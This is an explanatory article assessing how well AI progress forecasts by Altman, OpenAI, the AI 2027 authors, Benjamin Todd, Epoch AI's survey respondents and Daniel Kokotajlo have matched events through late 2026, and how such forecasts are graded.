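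Second Thoughts proposed about ten milestones, but by its own assessment only two met all its rules: excelling at the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a randomly chosen house. AI has since advanced much further on the first. In July 2026 several systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a similar contest for school students, but no company yet sold a robot that could handle everything in a family's laundry basket.

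## How accurate have staged forecasts been so far?

In June 2025, Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) gave a year for something close to each of the three stages: agents in 2025, new insights in 2026 and robots in 2027. The table shows grades for this sequence and for two other claims that Altman and OpenAI made about agents.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
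| The first agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | January 2025 | 2025 | Missed, except arguably in programming |
| 2025 "has seen" agents that do real cognitive work | June 2025 | 2025 | Right, but already true |
| 2026 "will likely" see systems that can figure out novel insights | June 2025 | 2026 | Right, in mathematics |
| 2027 "may" see robots that can do tasks in the real world | June 2025 | 2027 | Not yet due |
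| OpenAI will have an AI research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own definition and measurements |

Altman sounded less sure about each successive year. Coding agents were already in use by June 2025, so his claim about that year was not a forecast. His claim about 2026 came true when AI proved famous conjectures that autumn, at least one of them with a new construction. But Altman didn't say the systems would choose their own questions, so the forecast could come true without AI leading any research.

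Altman's forecast about robots is almost impossible to get wrong because its wording fits both the work robots already do in warehouses and car factories and much harder tasks, such as cleaning any kitchen. *Thanks For the Memos*, a commentary on the essay, called the sequence bold but noted how much depends on "may", "novel insights" and "tasks in the real world".

### Did agents join the workforce?

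Altman (2025) made the January claim in *Reflections*. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, soon said agents would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

A year later, the writer Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that none of it had happened. Coding agents had become impressive, but companies had not produced an equivalent for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. Newport also cited Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought "Decade of the Agent" was more accurate than the year of the agent.

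Newport was right about Weil's examples, but Altman had promised only the *first* agents, and programmers are part of the workforce. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year. This shows companies were paying for agents, but not that the companies' output had changed. In a METR experiment, experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025.

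Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its researchers worked. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Later in the year, Newport wrote that AI was clearly starting to affect office work, though in ways "weirder and less dire" than people had predicted. The small-business owners he interviewed were using it to write rough software tools that simplified parts of their operations. Altman said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a "jobs apocalypse".

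So Altman's claim was roughly a year early for research at his own company and is still only partly true elsewhere. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, made the stronger prediction that AI would reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest.

### The research intern

OpenAI's October 2025 target was to have an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026, according to Harvey (2025) in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the target "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

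OpenAI acknowledged that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

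Three weeks later, OpenAI's Tejal Patwardhan said that the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help (Constantin, 2026, *'We now have an AI research intern'*). This figure and the earlier one about interventions probably don't describe quite the same tasks, since the earlier one covers six months in which the models were improving. If they did, the models would have to succeed on more than two-thirds of the tasks, because unaided successes would be over a third of all attempts but under half of all successes.

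Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment, and that outsiders can't check the work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 days of agent work show how much OpenAI delegates, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

The claim is modest enough to believe, although both objections are fair. METR, which is independent of OpenAI, puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon at about a working week. The models' failures in Epoch AI's office tests don't contradict the claim, because a supervisor expects to correct an intern's work. OpenAI will find it much harder to use a generous definition to meet its next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

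### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, included enough numbers in the scenario to calculate later how fast events were moving relative to it. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measure a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as the scenario predicted.

The overall score in February 2026 was about 65%. The project calculated it by grouping its 15 predictions into categories and combining the category scores. A simple average of the predictions' scores would have been 75%, and their median 84%. The project preferred the lower figure because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule but is weaker evidence of what AI can do.

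The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The scenario forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The scenario's leading company reached a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, while OpenAI reached it in October. The scenario also gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the project estimated that the top American companies were no more than two months apart. Revenue was slightly higher than forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

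The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the expected pace when measured against the project's underlying model, or 0.66 times when measured against its published graph, which contained an error.

The other is the 17% pace for uplift, the speedup that AI gives to AI research. Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and that the 65% average obscured it. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland replied that uplift had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point than they had assumed in April 2025. That makes the 17% less alarming, but a lower starting point still delays everything that depends on uplift. With Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time, starting with half as much help from AI causes a five-month delay.

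In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and how it combined them. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the project had also dropped predictions whose dates had passed. These included its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted.

The scenario's biggest miss in August was expecting many more Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem than actually did. It also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the forecasters think they would have heard if that had happened. Actual revenue was well above the scenario's forecast. The scenario's leading company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

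*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from the fall of 2025, found reality about one month behind the scenario some six months after the scenario's publication. That implies a pace of about 83%, faster than the forecasters' own estimate of 65%, which would have put reality two months behind.

These grades don't cover the part of *AI 2027* that made it famous, the rapid automation of AI research, because that doesn't begin until 2027 in the scenario. A commenter on the Second Thoughts post says the scenario combines two stories, steady progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and argues that the first doesn't imply the second. Second Thoughts agrees that the scenario and its more skeptical rivals make similar predictions until AI becomes much stronger. Lifland thinks earlier evidence can distinguish between them, but worries that people won't update on it because it will need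 careful interpretation.

### Forecasters who were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months happened in six to 18 months. Altman's claim about the workforce roughly fits that rule.

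Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competition programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
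| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Solving a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still too low, which he blames on two mistakes. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misread low scores. On a hard test, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model can improve steadily for a long time while its score barely seems to move.

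The least accurate forecast was for mathematics, from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. A year earlier, the survey by Grace and colleagues had put the same kind of achievement at about 2050, so the estimate had moved later just before AI reached it. Todd gave the achievement only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

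A median forecast of 2054 still leaves some chance of success in 2026, so one early success doesn't prove that the researchers were unreasonable. But AI also beat the FrontierMath and programming forecasts by wide margins, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the errors.

Todd's review may overstate how much forecasters underestimated AI progress, because it appeared in October and many of the forecasts were for the end of December. AI can exceed a low forecast before the deadline, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline passes. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in annualized revenue for the leading companies is still open and may turn out to be too high. This bias is too small to explain a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%.

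Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. She then wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed more than 100 hours. In November, GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours. METR had changed its tasks, so the comparison is rough, but her first forecast now looks somewhat too low and her second much too high.

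### What 421 people expected of 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a larger set of forecasts, made by 421 people around the start of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and unusually bullish about AI. This is how their median forecasts for the end of the year turned out:

| Measure | Latest figure given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
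| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The group forecast progress on FrontierMath much more accurately than Todd did later. Its forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's August 2025 forecast for the end of *2026*. It was therefore possible to foresee the progress a year ahead, at least for people who already expected rapid change.

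The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for model autonomy, and all three ratings rose. The medians' average squared error, a common score for such forecasts, was 0.26, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Three related events are too few to judge the forecasters' skill, and OpenAI decided the outcomes itself.

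### A story written in 2021

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It tells a year-by-year story instead of giving probabilities. He graded it with the journalist Clara Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Many of its guesses about the technology were good. It predicted that models would write notes to themselves before answering, and that "bureaucracies" of several AIs would then call on each other and check one another's work, much as teams of agents do now. It expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026. It also predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China, though it dated them to 2024 instead of 2022. Kokotajlo thinks he was lucky to get so many of the years right.

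The story's largest miss was its prediction that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet until liberals and conservatives used separate technology by 2026. Kokotajlo now says he was probably wrong, although he thinks nobody has good data on how much AI propaganda there is. He also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did and the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but the shortage got worse.

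His forecast about agents is harder to grade. He correctly expected capable agents in 2025 that could browse the internet and run for long periods, but he thought companies would build them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. The companies instead used mathematics, programming and web research problems.

### Did adoption and physical work come late?

These results seem to fit a familiar pattern, in which AI does better than expected on tests and in mathematics but takes longer to spread through the economy and the physical world. The evidence mostly supports the first part of this pattern. The main exception is SWE-bench Verified, where 2025 scores were lower than both *AI 2027* and the survey had forecast.

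The second half holds up less well. People started using AI and paying for it sooner than most forecasters expected. In Kokotajlo's story, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he says the number is already in the billions. AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, but Todd and most other forecasters didn't expect one by now. The workforce claim was late only compared with what people who sell agents had predicted.

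Comparing Altman's forecasts about jobs with academics' forecasts about mathematics therefore can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the forecaster. Comparing forecasts by the same people is safer. The 421 forecasters were close or too low on most tests, far too low on revenue and three times too high on public concern. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. These two results aren't fully independent, because the AI Futures Project helped to write Epoch's review, but Kokotajlo's older story was wrong in a similar way about propaganda.

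These forecasters were most consistently too early in predicting when voters and governments would react to AI. One possible reason is that people who think AI is very important expect everyone else to notice soon.

The record on physical work is too thin to show a pattern. Chip factories came late, and self-driving taxis came later than Paul Christiano forecast, but a robot completed most of Benjie Holson's household challenges sooner than he expected, though unreliably. Collier suggested to Kokotajlo that bullish forecasters underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo called this a myth and noted that he had never predicted humanoid robots everywhere. That defends his own record, but the record includes too few forecasts about robots to show that such forecasts are reliable.

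### How the grading affects the grades

Most of these forecasters graded themselves, though not always favorably. The AI Futures Project graded itself more harshly than its outside reviewer did, and Todd concluded that his own forecasts were too slow. Who did the grading matters less than whether outsiders can repeat it. Anyone can compare *AI 2027*'s SWE-bench forecast with the published scores, but only OpenAI can count how often its researchers step in to help an agent.

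A bigger problem is that people choose which forecasts to revisit by how they turned out. Collier interviewed Kokotajlo about his 2021 story because it had turned out, in her words, "frighteningly accurate". Forgotten stories from the same year don't lead to interviews. If a hundred people had written such stories, the most accurate would look impressive even if they had all been guessing. Newport's choice has the opposite bias, because a prominent failure makes a good subject for an article about hype.

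The State of AI Report avoids this by grading every forecast it makes. Of 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count as half and 67% if they count in full. These rates measure skill only if we have some idea of how hard the forecasts were, because getting half of a set of long shots right takes far more skill than scoring 95% on near-certainties.

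Words like "may" cause the same difficulty. Altman never said how likely he thought it was that agents would join the workforce in 2025, so nobody can tell how much the miss counts against him. If he meant a 30% chance, the miss was the more likely outcome and barely counts, but if he meant 80%, it counts for much more.

How much credit Kokotajlo deserves also depends on how the forecast will be used. He deserves full credit for 2025 if the only question is when useful agents would arrive. But his Diplomacy forecast should somewhat lower trust in his account of the *next* stage, because that account also relies on progress following a particular route, from automated coding to automated research and then to everything else.
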